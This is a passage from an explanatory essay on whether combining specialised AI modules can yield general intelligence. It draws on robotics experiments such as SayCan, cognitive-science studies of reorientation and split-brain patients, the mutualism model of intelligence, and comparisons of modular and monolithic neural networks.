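The language model gives a higher score to picking up the rook straight away, but the rook isn't in view, so the product for that action is only 0.06. The product for going to the sofa is 0.24, so the robot goes there. Once the rook is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.7, giving a product of 0.42, which would probably be the highest. Multiplying makes sense if a failed skill gets the robot no further and the language model's score is a fair measure of usefulness.

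Ahn and colleagues gave 101 instructions to a wheeled robot with one arm in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged that it chose the right skills for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The researchers could add skills without changing the language model. After they added skills for using a drawer, the robot planned correctly for all 21 requests that involved a drawer, but it completed only 33% of them because it handled the drawer poorly.

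The connection was still limited, because after each step the language model received the name of the skill but no report of what had happened. If the engineers added "compare the two chess positions" as a skill, the chess engine would run, but its scores would never reach the language model, so the owner would get no answer. A follow-up system sent success reports and descriptions of the scene back to the language model as text, and chess scores could be sent the same way.

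SayCan is now mainly of historical interest, but newer systems divide the work in a similar way. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025), one model plans and sends instructions in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model. Figure's Helix 02 (2026) combines a slow network for scenes and language with faster networks for movement.

### Training the parts after joining them

SayCan left the language model and the skills unchanged. The alternative, called joint fine-tuning, is to connect trained modules and then train them further together. The PaLM-E stacking experiment did this only in part, because the language model stayed frozen.

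A cautious team could start by freezing the recogniser and the planner and training only a small network between them. This network could read the recogniser's internal numbers, which may well differ for a rook and a pawn even if the recogniser labels both "chess piece". If that didn't help enough, the team could unfreeze the recogniser, so that training on failed errands also changes what it detects.

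The chess engine is harder to include, since corrections can't pass through its hand-written rules. The team could train a neural network to imitate the engine's scores and pass the corrections through that network instead. Or it could use trial and error, making small random changes to the recogniser and keeping those that lead to more correct answers. Trial and error works with almost any module, because corrections don't have to pass through it. But each errand then shows only whether the answer was correct, not which way to adjust each setting, so the robot might need a huge number of errands.

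Joint fine-tuning has drawbacks that joining models through text avoids. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is expensive for models with over a hundred billion settings and can make a model less general and less robust. It also makes the parts harder to replace, because once the recogniser has adapted to this planner, the recogniser's developers can't simply send an improved version.

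### Parts that are almost independent

The more strongly the parts' jobs interact, the more information the connections between them have to carry. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each part depends only on the combined effect of the others, not on the details of what each one does.

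Simon's example was heat in a building. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, and better-insulated walls separate the rooms. Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in a room halves every minute, while the difference between the averages of two rooms shrinks by 1% a minute. Two cubicles that start 20 degrees apart will be within 0.02 degrees of each other after ten minutes. Two rooms that start 10 degrees apart will still be about 9 degrees apart after ten minutes, and about half a degree apart after five hours. By then each room has changed the other's temperature, and it makes no difference which cubicle within each room started out warmer.

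The humanoid's modules could affect each other in a similar way. The chess engine and the walking controller don't affect each other from one second to the next. Over a day, though, a wasteful gait drains the battery and leaves less power for chess, and the chess engine is affected only by the total drain. If the modules keep learning, the slow effects can be larger. A planner that avoids the dark area around the sofa will rarely take the camera there, so the recogniser will get few chances to learn what a chess piece looks like in low light.

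This also helps explain when a thin interface is enough. Keeping balance and playing chess are close to independent, so their modules need to exchange very little. Working out where the rook went is different if Fodor is right about thinking, because a small detail from any module might settle it, and a summary would probably leave that detail out. Building a general robot from thinly connected modules therefore depends on most household problems being more like balancing during a chess game than like finding the rook, and nobody seems to have counted how many are.

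### What remains of the objection

A connection can still carry too little information. The workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace, and the captions left out visual details. Engineers can often fix this by widening the interface, once someone notices what is missing.

A connection can also carry signals that the receiver can't use. SayCan's skill network took text as its input, so Ahn and colleagues tried giving it people's requests directly, without a language model to break them down. It completed none of the 101 instructions, not even single steps such as letting go of a can. The network had learned from short standard commands and presumably couldn't interpret anything else. It needed more training, or something to translate the requests, rather than a wider interface.

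In SayCan the translator was a large language model, so the earlier doubt about a manager AI applies here too: the generality may come from the connecting model. The SayCan experiments included some removal tests that bear on this:

| Version of SayCan | What the raters judged | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | Plans | 84% |
| Complete system | Actions | 74% |
| No value functions | Plans | 67% |
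| No language model, request matched to the nearest known command | Actions | 9% |
| No language model, request sent straight to the skill network | Actions | 0% |

The evidence that the language model supplied the generality is weaker than these figures make it seem. The raters judged plans in one case and actions in the other. Also, removing a part shows only that the system needed it. Removing the arm would also have reduced the score for actions to zero, but that would not show that the robot's generality was in its arm.

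Without a language model, the version that looked for the nearest known command still completed 60% of the single-step requests, but none of the others. Without value functions, the system still planned most kinds of request fairly well, but its success fell from 64% to 18% on requests that depended on the current state of the robot and the room. So the language model seems to have helped the system interpret open-ended requests, while the value functions seem to have supplied information about the present situation. When the researchers used a weaker language model with the same skills, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 70%.

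Zeng and colleagues used their joined models to write captions for pictures in articles. The models scored 38.9 on CIDEr, compared with 11.3 for a system trained specifically for that task. But in another removal test, the language model did comparably well with only the article. The captions may have closely followed the articles, or the language model's training data may have included some of the captions. Either way, most of that success didn't come from combining vision with language.

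The fixed table of rules suggested earlier would be too crude a replacement for the humanoid's language model, because it couldn't connect the modules on an errand nobody foresaw. A fairer replacement would be a small network that can pass any message between the modules but has learned only from the robot's own errands, so it lacks broad knowledge of the world. To test the language model without the five specialists, a person could describe to it exactly what the camera shows and carry out its instructions literally.

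If the robot with the small network handled most unforeseen errands, the generality would have come from the combination. If it failed, and the language model did about as well with the literal-minded helper as with the five modules, nearly all the generality would have come from the language model. The robot might also succeed only with both the language model and the specialist modules, for instance on questions that need the chess engine's score. The specialists would then be contributing knowledge as well as perception and movement. The SayCan results suggest that the small network would do badly, but the SayCan experiments did not include this comparison.

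Someone who believes in combining narrow systems could reply that a language model is also narrow, since its basic training consists of predicting text, and that SayCan therefore did combine narrow systems. The reply has some force, because training on one kind of task can produce broad abilities. But it changes the proposal, because the breadth would then come from what one module had learned before anyone connected it to the others. A sixth or seventh specialist would add skills to the robot but do little to help it handle an errand that nobody had planned.

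## What human minds show about joining specialised parts

Both supporters and sceptics of joining narrow systems cite the human mind. Minsky treated it as proof that mindless parts can add up to a mind, while Fodor thought human reasoning depends on something that a collection of sealed modules lacks. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied more directly how people combine information from different mental systems, and what happens when something disrupts that process.

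### Modules all the way through

Fodor confined modules to perception and language, but the psychologist Leda Cosmides and her collaborator Tooby argued that thinking also consists of specialised systems, for jobs such as avoiding predators, choosing mates and noticing cheats. In their view, called massive modularity, the mind has no general-purpose reasoner behind these systems.

Part of their case is Tooby's iron law, that a program good at one thing is bad at others. They also argue that a reasoner with no built-in knowledge would have too many plans to search. If it had ten options at each of six steps, it would have to compare a million plans, nearly all of them useless. A specialised system considers only a few, because evolution has already excluded most of the rest. A general reasoner would also need a general test of success, which is hard to define because a good choice of food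 has little in common with a good choice of ally.

Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from the type of card puzzle that Brooks's group also cited. Each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the four visible sides read "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". Asked to check the rule that beer drinkers must be over 18, most people correctly turn over "beer" and "16". Most people choose the wrong cards when a rule of the same form links letters with digits. Cosmides attributed the difference to a module for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Critics answer that one puzzle can't support a whole theory of the mind, and that the two versions differ in more than their subject.

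Even if Cosmides is right that people have a specialised module for detecting cheats, the theory that the mind is made up mostly of such modules, known as massive modularity, still faces an objection Fodor raised against Kurzban. Fodor argued that a mind without an executive has nothing to combine beliefs from different modules.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that language does the combining. He defends massive modularity, although his modules are less strictly sealed than Fodor's. Suppose someone needs to remember that a toy is to the left of a blue wall. His account goes roughly like this:

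1. One module represents the shape of the room and where the toy is in relation to it. Another represents the colours of the walls.
2. The language system, which is itself a module, has words linked to both. Its grammar can combine any noun with any adjective, so it can form "left of the blue wall".
3. The person says the sentence silently. The system that normally understands other people's speech takes it in and makes its content available to the other modules, much as a global workspace broadcasts whatever wins the competition.
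4. The modules respond to the sentence, and their new outputs can go into another one.

If this works, a mind can combine beliefs from different fields without a central reasoner that has access to everything. It would also support the idea of joining a robot's modules through English.

Fodor's argument against any theory of this type is that a child can learn what "left of the blue wall" means only by linking the phrase to a thought the child can already have, so language can't be what makes the thought possible. The usual reply is that the child learns the words separately. "Left" gets its meaning from the system for shape and "blue" from the system for colour, and grammar then produces a combination that neither system could represent. The reply seems to work for left and blue, but it doesn't explain why the language system combines those two out of everything the modules are producing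 at that moment. In the case of the crushed rook, "I stepped on it" is easy to form once something has selected the crunch and the bump.

### Lost in a rectangular room

Carruthers relied heavily on experiments about how people recover their bearings. In a rectangular room, a corner with a long wall on its left looks just like the corner diagonally opposite. Someone who has lost their bearings can therefore use the room's shape to narrow four corners down to two. If one of the short walls is blue, they can use its colour to tell which of the two is right.

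In 1986 the psychologist Ken Cheng showed rats where food was in a rectangular box, disorientated them, and put them back to look for it. The walls differed in brightness and the corners had different patterns and smells, but the rats searched the correct corner and its diagonal opposite at similar rates. Rats can use brightness and smell in other tasks. Cheng concluded that they find their bearings with a "geometric module" that takes in only shape.

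Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, ran a version of this with people. Their room was about 1.9 by 1.2 metres, with white cloth walls and identical red panels in the corners. An experimenter hid a ring of keys behind one panel while a student watched. The student then closed their eyes, turned around at least ten times and tried to find the keys. For children between 18 and 24 months old, a parent hid a toy, then picked up the child, covered the child's eyes and turned slowly. Sixteen students and sixteen children searched in the white room and in the same room with one short wall covered in blue. Their first three searches, 48 for each group in each room, went as follows:

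| Group and room | Correct corner | Diagonally opposite | Other two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all white | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Students, one blue wall | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Children, all white | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Children, one blue wall | 15 | 25 | 8 |

With the blue wall in place, the children went to one of the two corners with the right shape 40 times out of 48, compared with about 24 expected from guessing, so they remembered the shape of the room. But they went to the wrong one of those two corners more often than the right one, even though the experimenter had tapped on the blue wall to draw their attention to it. A toy truck and a toy bear were no more useful as landmarks.

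Children of this age do use colour to find things when they haven't lost their bearings. So the child had probably registered the colour of the wall, but the process that re-established the child's bearings didn't use it. This is very close to what Fodor meant by encapsulation.

Hermer and Spelke asked twelve of the students how they had decided where to look. All twelve mentioned the colour of the blue wall, but only one mentioned the shape of the white room without prompting. Many thought they had been guessing in the white room, though they had chosen a corner of the right shape nearly every time. They had access to the result of the process that used shape but apparently not to its steps.

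Hermer's later work suggested that language is what changes between the ages of two and eighteen. Among children aged five to seven, success at finding an object to the left or right of a coloured wall correlated with saying phrases such as "left of the orange one", but not with age, non-verbal IQ, vocabulary or even understanding of spatial words. Because speech and search success could improve together without one causing the other, she and her colleagues tried to stop adults from using language.

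### Repeating the news while searching

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, had sixteen students search the room with the blue wall while repeating recorded newspaper articles word by word, with no long pauses. The researchers assumed that people can't use their language system for two jobs at once. Like the children, the students searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite about equally often. When they stopped repeating the articles, they went to the correct corner again.

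To check whether repeating speech was simply distracting, Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had another sixteen students clap along with a rhythm that kept changing. Clapping was at least as demanding as repeating speech, judging by a separate test in which people had to spot a letter among distractors. The clappers still searched the correct corner much more often than the opposite one, but they did worse than when they weren't clapping, so some of the interference had nothing to do with words.

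The students could still notice and remember the blue wall while repeating speech. In another experiment, the team hid a sticker directly behind either the blue wall or the white one, then carried both walls out of the room and asked which one had the sticker. Nearly all the students who were still repeating speech chose correctly. When the hiding place was a corner to the left or right of one of the walls, they remembered which side it was on but chose the two colours equally often. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues estimated that separate losses in memory for shape and colour would add up to about 10%, but the actual loss was much larger. The students seemed able to remember the colour and the side separately but not to combine them.

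This is the best evidence for Carruthers's proposal, and it seems to demonstrate the objection from the robot debate. Two systems each had part of the answer, but the person couldn't combine the parts while the connection between the systems was busy.

### Clearer instructions and larger rooms

The result depended on details of the experiment. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had told the students in the first experiment only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated that experiment in a room of the same size. They gave one group the same vague instructions. They told a second group that they would have to find a hidden object after spinning around, and gave them a practice trial. A third group got the vague instructions and a different second task, which was to picture a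 block letter and say whether each corner was at the top or bottom edge or, in some trials, at the outside edge.

| Instructions and second task | Students | Correct without second task | Correct with second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, repeating speech | 19 | 83% | 67% |
| Clear, repeating speech | 19 | 94% | 87% |
| Vague, picturing letters | 16 | 89% | 52% |

A person who used only the room's shape would be right about half the time. Students who repeated speech did better than that even with vague instructions, so they must have used the blue wall to some extent. With clear instructions, repeating speech made no significant difference. Picturing letters impaired performance the most, although it needs little language beyond the words "yes" and "no". Students who pictured letters performed about as well as they did in a room with no blue wall.

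The group with clear instructions also had the practice trial and did the tasks in varying order, so the instructions may not fully explain its performance. But other studies had similar results. Ratliff (2008) reports in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* that neither second task stopped people from using the coloured wall in a larger room. Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues found in *Spatial reorientation* that repeating speech did not impair reorientation in a large square room.

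*Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation* (Bek, Blades and colleagues, 2009) tested the role of grammar more directly. If people need words and grammar to join shape and colour, repeating real sentences should interfere more than repeating meaningless syllables. The 24 adults analysed did both, and their accuracy stayed well above chance in each case. It was, if anything, slightly lower with the syllables. A later study, *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, found that repeating meaningful speech interfered only when the instructions were unclear and there were irrelevant things to look at.

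The evidence from children has weakened as well. Learmonth, Newcombe and colleagues (2008) note that in larger rooms, children as young as 18 months use features such as a coloured wall. Nardini (2008) found that children of 18 to 24 months use wall colours when the experiment's design doesn't favour shape. Chicks, pigeons, fish and monkeys have all combined shape with colour or other features without language. Animals often get far more training than students do, so their success may show only that there is a slower way to combine this information.

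Spelke's side still defends its position. Lee and Spelke (2010) point out that children still rely only on the room's shape when the room is small, when the hiding place stands away from the walls, or when they can't explore. One theory they describe keeps a geometric module that works largely independently of everything else.

Newcombe prefers the explanation that people weigh cues by how reliable and noticeable they are. A standard rule of this type weights each cue by one over the square of its typical error. If the typical error for colour is twice that for shape, colour gets a fifth of the total weight and shape gets four-fifths. In a large room the coloured wall is farther away, which makes it a steadier landmark and could explain why people, including children, use it more there. This rule can work without language or sealed modules.

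So language seems to help people join shape and colour, particularly when they don't know what they will have to remember, but they can manage without it. Carruthers's larger claim remains mostly untested, because shape and colour are both visual facts about the same room. Language could well matter more when people join a crunch underfoot with a missing chess piece, which the experiments didn't test. For the humanoid, it would be reasonable to combine the route planner's and the recogniser's estimates numerically and use English only for combinations that nobody had planned.

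### When surgeons cut the connection

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In some people with severe epilepsy, surgeons cut it to stop seizures from spreading. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who reported the case of the shovel and the chicken shed, began testing such patients in the 1960s.

Each half of the brain receives visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. If an experimenter briefly shows a split-brain patient a picture of a spoon on the left, only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient typically claims to have seen nothing, because the left hemisphere controls speech, but can pick out a spoon by touch with the left hand. The patient also can't say whether a picture on the left matches one on the right, because neither hemisphere can use the information the other received.

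Yet these patients walk, cook and hold conversations much as they did before the operation, and most of them don't feel like two people. Their hemispheres still share a body, eyes that move together, and deeper connections that the operation leaves intact. One hemisphere can sometimes get information from the movements the other causes, as each of Cog's arms did through the Slinky.

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that the division was less complete than in textbook accounts. Both of the patients they tested could tell that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in view, whether they answered in words, with the left hand or with the right. But the patients couldn't compare things on the two sides. Pinto concluded that cutting the corpus callosum splits perception but leaves consciousness whole. The claim about consciousness is controversial, because the two halves of the brain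 might still pass each other something as simple as "there, on the left" through bodily cues or deeper connections.

*Visual integration across fixation*, a later paper from Pinto's group, describes a patient who no longer combined the two sides automatically but could still do it deliberately, and who was unaware that anything was missing. Likewise, if the robot's modules failed to exchange some piece of information, we shouldn't expect the robot to report the failure, because its speech system would have no sign that the information existed.

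One patient's surgery let researchers study how much connection a brain needs between its halves. The surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped early because an artery in the area was becoming congested. This left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, according to UC Santa Barbara. The researchers scanned the patient's brain, expecting it to look like a split brain with a little communication between the halves, perhaps for vision.

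*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, published in 2025, reports that a small remnant of the corpus callosum was enough to keep activity in one patient's two hemispheres fully integrated. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues gave the same patient the usual behavioural tests. Patients with a complete cut showed the familiar failures, but this patient performed as though the whole corpus callosum were there.

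This result conflicts with earlier cases. Some patients who had kept a third of the same rear section could pass visual information across but nothing else, which suggested that each part of the tract carried its own type of signal. The results may differ because the brain needs time to reorganise, but one new patient isn't enough to tell.

The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to join modules through a narrow connection, since two parts can lose most of their connection without losing most of their cooperation. But a centimetre of corpus callosum is still a wide connection by the standards of robotics, probably containing millions of the tract's roughly 200 million fibres. Unlike newly joined modules, the hemispheres had also exchanged signals for the patient's whole life before the operation, and each had presumably learned what the other's signals meant.

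### Abilities that help each other grow

The evidence so far is about how fully developed parts communicate. Separate abilities might also influence each other much more slowly, as they develop. The objector in the exchange about driverless cars thought modules could not do this.

Scores on different kinds of mental test are nearly always positively correlated, so people who do well on vocabulary tests, for example, tend to do well on puzzles with shapes. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman summarised these correlations with a single number for each person, the general factor or *g*. The correlations alone don't show that *g* measures some general-purpose part of the mind.

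Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the correlations could arise without any such part. They borrowed a model from ecology, where two species that help each other both grow more than either would alone. In their mutualism model, ability $i$ has a level $x_i$ that changes over time:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

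The first term describes an ability growing by itself. It grows at a rate set by $a_i$, then slows and stops at a capacity $K_i$, which depends on the person's genes and surroundings. The second term adds the help from other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. For instance, a larger vocabulary might make it easier to follow an explanation of a puzzle, and skill at puzzles might make it easier to work out what a new word means.

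Take two abilities that help each other equally, with coupling $m$ between 0 and 1. When growth stops, each ability equals its own capacity plus $m$ times the other ability:

$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$$

Solving these gives

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + mK_2}{1-m^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2 + mK_1}{1-m^2}$$

Suppose both capacities average 100 and $m$ is 0.5. An average person ends up at 200 on both abilities. Someone whose first capacity is 120 and whose second is 100 ends up at about 227 and 213. Their second ability is above average, though their capacity for it is only average, because their stronger first ability raised it.

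Now suppose that the two capacities vary by the same amount from person to person and are completely independent of each other. Each final ability contains some of both capacities, so the abilities are correlated anyway:

$$r = \frac{2m}{1+m^2}$$

The correlation between two abilities is 0 when the coupling $m$ between them is 0, about 0.2 when $m$ is 0.1, and 0.8 when $m$ is 0.5. With more abilities, much weaker coupling can produce a sizeable correlation. A coupling of 0.05 gives a correlation of only about 0.1 if there are two abilities, but about 0.5 between any two of sixteen abilities that all help each other by that amount. The test scores would then show a general factor even though nothing in any individual mind corresponded to it.

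This is probably the most hopeful result in psychology for people who think narrow parts can become something more. But the model assumes that the parts are still developing. If all the growth rates $a_i$ are set to zero, every ability stays where it started, however large the coupling is. The same applies to the five teams' modules, because their settings are frozen.

### Other explanations of the general factor

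Several other accounts fit the same correlations. Spearman thought of *g* as something like a supply of mental energy that every task draws on. If he was right, a general resource comes first and the separate abilities depend on it, which would favour the view that a general intelligence has to be integrated from the start.

Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that no shared resource was necessary to explain why test scores correlate. He supposed that the mind has many small independent elements and that each test uses a large sample of them. If there are a hundred elements and two tests each use a random fifty, they will share about 25. Half of what affects one score then affects the other too, and the correlation is about 0.5. In this model, the scores correlate only because the tests reuse some of the same elements, which don't help each other.

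In a more recent theory, Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway argue that tests overlap mainly in a few processes for holding information in mind and controlling attention. A weakness in these processes limits performance on almost any test, even if the more specialised skills are excellent. Similarly, a poor scheduler or a workspace with too little capacity would limit the robot's performance across tasks, even if each module worked well.

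A single round of test scores can't easily separate these theories, because all of them predict positive correlations. Following people over time is more informative. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested teenagers and young adults twice, and reported in 2017 that those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this result, but the result doesn't exclude the other theories, since abilities could help each other and also share a resource.

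None of these theories, however, is about whether one person is generally intelligent. A correlation across people describes how they differ, so every member of a population can be generally intelligent even if their scores show no general factor. For example, a thousand identical robots that could each learn any household task would all get the same scores, leaving no differences to correlate.

A general factor can also appear when the modules are not connected. If a thousand copies of the side-by-side robot, with its five unconnected modules, had batteries of varying quality, the robots with weak batteries would walk more slowly, recognise fewer objects per minute and search fewer chess moves. Scores on all five skills would rise and fall together from robot to robot, and a statistician would find a strong general factor, even though none of the robots could combine its skills to fetch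 the chess piece from under the sofa.

So a *g* factor in people isn't evidence that the human mind has a general-purpose core, and the mutualism account of *g* doesn't explain how people handle new tasks. The mutualism model starts with a fixed list of abilities and describes how strong each one becomes. It doesn't describe how people gain an ability that isn't on the list, such as playing a newly invented card game.

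### What carries over to machines

The human mind shows that a general intelligence can contain specialised parts, but not that the parts came first. A person's systems for shape, colour and speech grow from one set of genes into one brain, use the same kind of nerve cell, and learn from the same events at the same time. When a child hears "blue" while looking at a blue wall, the colour and speech systems can adjust to each other. The humanoid's recogniser and speech system have no such shared history.

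The timing of the connections seems to matter too. People born without a corpus callosum usually show much milder signs of disconnection than adults who have had it surgically cut. Their brains apparently make more use of other routes as they develop, while an adult brain that has relied on the corpus callosum for decades has much more trouble replacing it. This suggests that how well the parts cooperate depends on whether they could adapt to their connection, as well as on how wide it was.

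That is a reason for engineers to be cautious about generalising from the patient with the centimetre of fibres. A narrow link may be enough for modules that have already learned to use each other's signals, but it might do very little for newly connected ones.

Machines may not have to develop as children do. Nobody can give two adults' brains a shared format and retrain them together, but engineers can do roughly that with neural networks, as they did with PaLM-E's image encoder. If later training can teach modules to use each other's output, as development does for the parts of a human brain, then the five teams' separate starts matter less than whether their modules can still be retrained.

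## Modular and integrated systems compared in software

SayCan and PaLM-E differed in their skills, training data and language models, so comparing them can't show what dividing a system into modules contributes. To find that out, researchers need to change the architecture while keeping the task, and ideally the data and computation, the same. They have done this mostly in software, where a team can train thousands of small networks or give the same question to one AI agent and then to several.

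"Modular" means something different in each comparison, and the modules always have something in common that the humanoid's five finished products lack:

| Comparison | What counts as a module | What the modules share |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks on artificial tasks | A part of the network | Designers, data and usually a training run |
| Simulated household instructions | A network for one type of step | Starting settings and joint training |
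| Inside language models | A group of artificial neurons | One training run |
| Teams of agents | A language model with its own instructions | General-purpose abilities |

### Learning to divide the work

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial tasks whose rules they knew. In a simple task of this type, the network receives two numbers and a code for the rule. Given 1 and 2, it should answer 3 if the code means "add" and 2 if the code means "multiply". The real tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, such as different weighted sums of the inputs. They compared four designs:

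- **Monolithic:** one large network receives the numbers and the code.
- **Modular:** there are as many modules as rules. Each module receives everything and produces an answer and a confidence score, which determines its weight in the final answer.
- **Modular with restricted routing:** the weights depend only on the code, so the numbers can't distract the network when it chooses a module.
- **Modular with assigned rules:** the researchers give each module one rule.

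In the modular designs, the final answer is the sum of the modules' answers $\hat{y}_m$, multiplied by their weights $p_m$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_m p_m \hat{y}_m$$

If the adding module outputs 3 with a weight of 0.9 and the multiplying module outputs 2 with a weight of 0.1, the system outputs 2.9, which is wrong even though each module applies its own rule perfectly.

The networks with assigned rules did best most of the time, and their lead was larger when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn how to divide the work usually beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin. With just a few rules, monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better.

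The ordinary modular networks often divided the work badly. Some modules did nothing while others handled two rules, a failure called collapse. Mittal and colleagues measured it partly by how little the system used its least active module:

$$C = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

$R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is the share of the work that module $m$ does. With four modules and four equally common rules, $C$ is 0 if each module does a quarter of the work, 0.6 if the least active module does 10%, and 1 if any module does nothing. Collapse got worse as the number of rules grew, and restricted routing helped only slightly.

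A large enough monolithic network can compute anything the modular designs can. The assigned modules therefore performed better because they made a good solution easier to learn, which was possible only because the researchers knew the rules. Nobody has a list of rules for ordinary household problems. The humanoid's engineers divided its work by hand into walking, recognising, speaking, planning and chess, but the search for the crushed rook doesn't divide into those tasks.

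### When modules need fewer examples

Mittal and colleagues gave every network unlimited fresh data, so they couldn't test whether modules reduce the number of examples needed. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) addressed that question mathematically in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*.

Suppose an answer depends on six quantities, each with ten possible values. A complete table of answers has a million entries. But if the answer is a sum of six contributions, each depending on a different quantity, sixty numbers are enough. A seventh quantity would make the table ten times as long, but the sum would need only ten more numbers.

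Their theory covers tasks of a similar form:

$$f(x) = \frac{f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of pieces in the task, and $x_j$ is the small part of the input $x$ that the piece $f_j$ depends on. As the number of ways the input can vary increases, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially, while the number needed by a modular network with the same structure as the task stays constant.

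The theory simplifies by treating a network as a linear function of its settings. In practice, giving a network modules was not enough, so Boopathy and colleagues developed a training method that directs each module to the part of the input it needs. The method improved performance on artificial curves and an image task, both of which had a modular structure.

Chess shows what happens when the structure of a modular system doesn't match the problem. A beginner judges a position by adding up the usual values of the pieces, and a set of small modules that each take one piece as input could learn to do this from a few games. But a rook that can deliver checkmate on the next move is worth far more than usual, and whether it can do so depends on where the other pieces are. Modules that each take only one piece as input, with their scores added together, can't learn this, however many games they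 train on.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing giant language models with "societies" of small specialist models. They cite the advantage of modular networks under the same condition, that the parts match the structure of the task. They expect the specialists to share explicit descriptions of facts and rules, which would give them a common interface. But their plan still uses a small general-purpose language model to divide up each request first, so at least one model in the society has to be fairly broad.

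### Following instructions around a simulated house

*Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* (Corona, Fried and colleagues, 2020) made a more realistic comparison using ALFRED, a test in which a simulated robot follows written instructions such as picking up a pan and putting it in the sink. The tasks consist of eight types of step, including going somewhere, picking something up and cleaning it. The paper compared one network that handled every step with a system that had a module for each type. A controller used the instructions to choose the order of the modules, and got the order exactly right for 96% of the instructions in a validation test.

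| Test | One network | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, familiar rooms | 69% | 68% |
| Separate steps, unfamiliar rooms | 46% | 57% |
| Separate steps in a new type of task, familiar rooms | 29% | 37% |
| Separate steps in a new type of task, unfamiliar rooms | 13% | 24% |
| Steps completed during whole tasks, familiar rooms | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Steps completed during whole tasks, unfamiliar rooms | 7.1% | 7.0% |

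The new type of task was to pick up two objects and put them somewhere, whereas the training tasks usually involved only one object. The modules did better at individual steps in new conditions, but not at whole tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

Walking probably accounts for much of the difference. In the tests of separate steps, the researchers moved the robot along an expert's route to the point where the step began. In a whole task, it had to get there by itself, so it couldn't wash a pan unless it first reached the sink. The modular system succeeded at cleaning objects in unfamiliar rooms 67% of the time, compared with 28%, but it completed only 14% of the "go to" steps, compared with 23%.

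These modules were also far from independent. Corona and colleagues started each one as a copy of the trained single network, then trained them together, so corrections passed from one module to another. The modules shared some components, including the one that read the instructions. The researchers based the division into modules on labels in the training data. The result supports dividing a network by type of step, but gives little evidence about whether networks finished by different teams can be joined.

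### One network for unrelated tasks

Designers often use separate modules to avoid interference between tasks. According to an influential 1991 paper on modular networks, training one network on different subtasks generally makes it slow to learn and poor at generalising. In *One Network Fits All?*, Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021) asked whether this has to happen.

In their set-up, each example pairs an input with a code for the task. They proved that a simple two-layer network, trained in the standard way, can learn many unrelated tasks at once. If the tasks are simple classifications and their examples form well-separated clusters, the data needed grows roughly as the sum of what each task would need alone. Five tasks that need 1,000 examples each would need about 5,000 together, ignoring constant factors.

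The network may need many more training examples if the code is hard to interpret. Suppose it has to identify the task through a series of $h$ yes-or-no choices based on $d$ entries in the code. This can distinguish $2^h$ tasks, but the number of examples needed grows roughly as $d^h$. With ten choices and ten entries, there are about 1,000 tasks, and $d^h$ is ten billion. Agarwala and colleagues proved a matching lower limit. A clear signal that the task is chess could therefore save the humanoid a lot of training, even if one network handled every job.

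They conclude that combining tasks doesn't fundamentally impair learning, though it can require more data. This weakens the argument that unrelated skills must have separate modules. But their network does one task at a time. They contrast it with earlier work by Musslick and colleagues, who found that tasks can interfere when a network does several at once. The humanoid has to keep its balance while it talks, so it may still need some separation between those skills.

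### Modules that form during training

A single network can also develop specialised parts that nobody designed. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. Neuroscientists have linked each domain to a different network in the human brain.

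Their method went roughly like this:

1. They wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. They ran both problems through the model and recorded how active each neuron was.
3. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the answers.
4. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimates and compared these sets across tasks.

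The estimate for neuron $i$ is its change in activity between the two problems, multiplied by how strongly the model's preference between the two answers depends on that neuron:

$$a_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\, g_i$$

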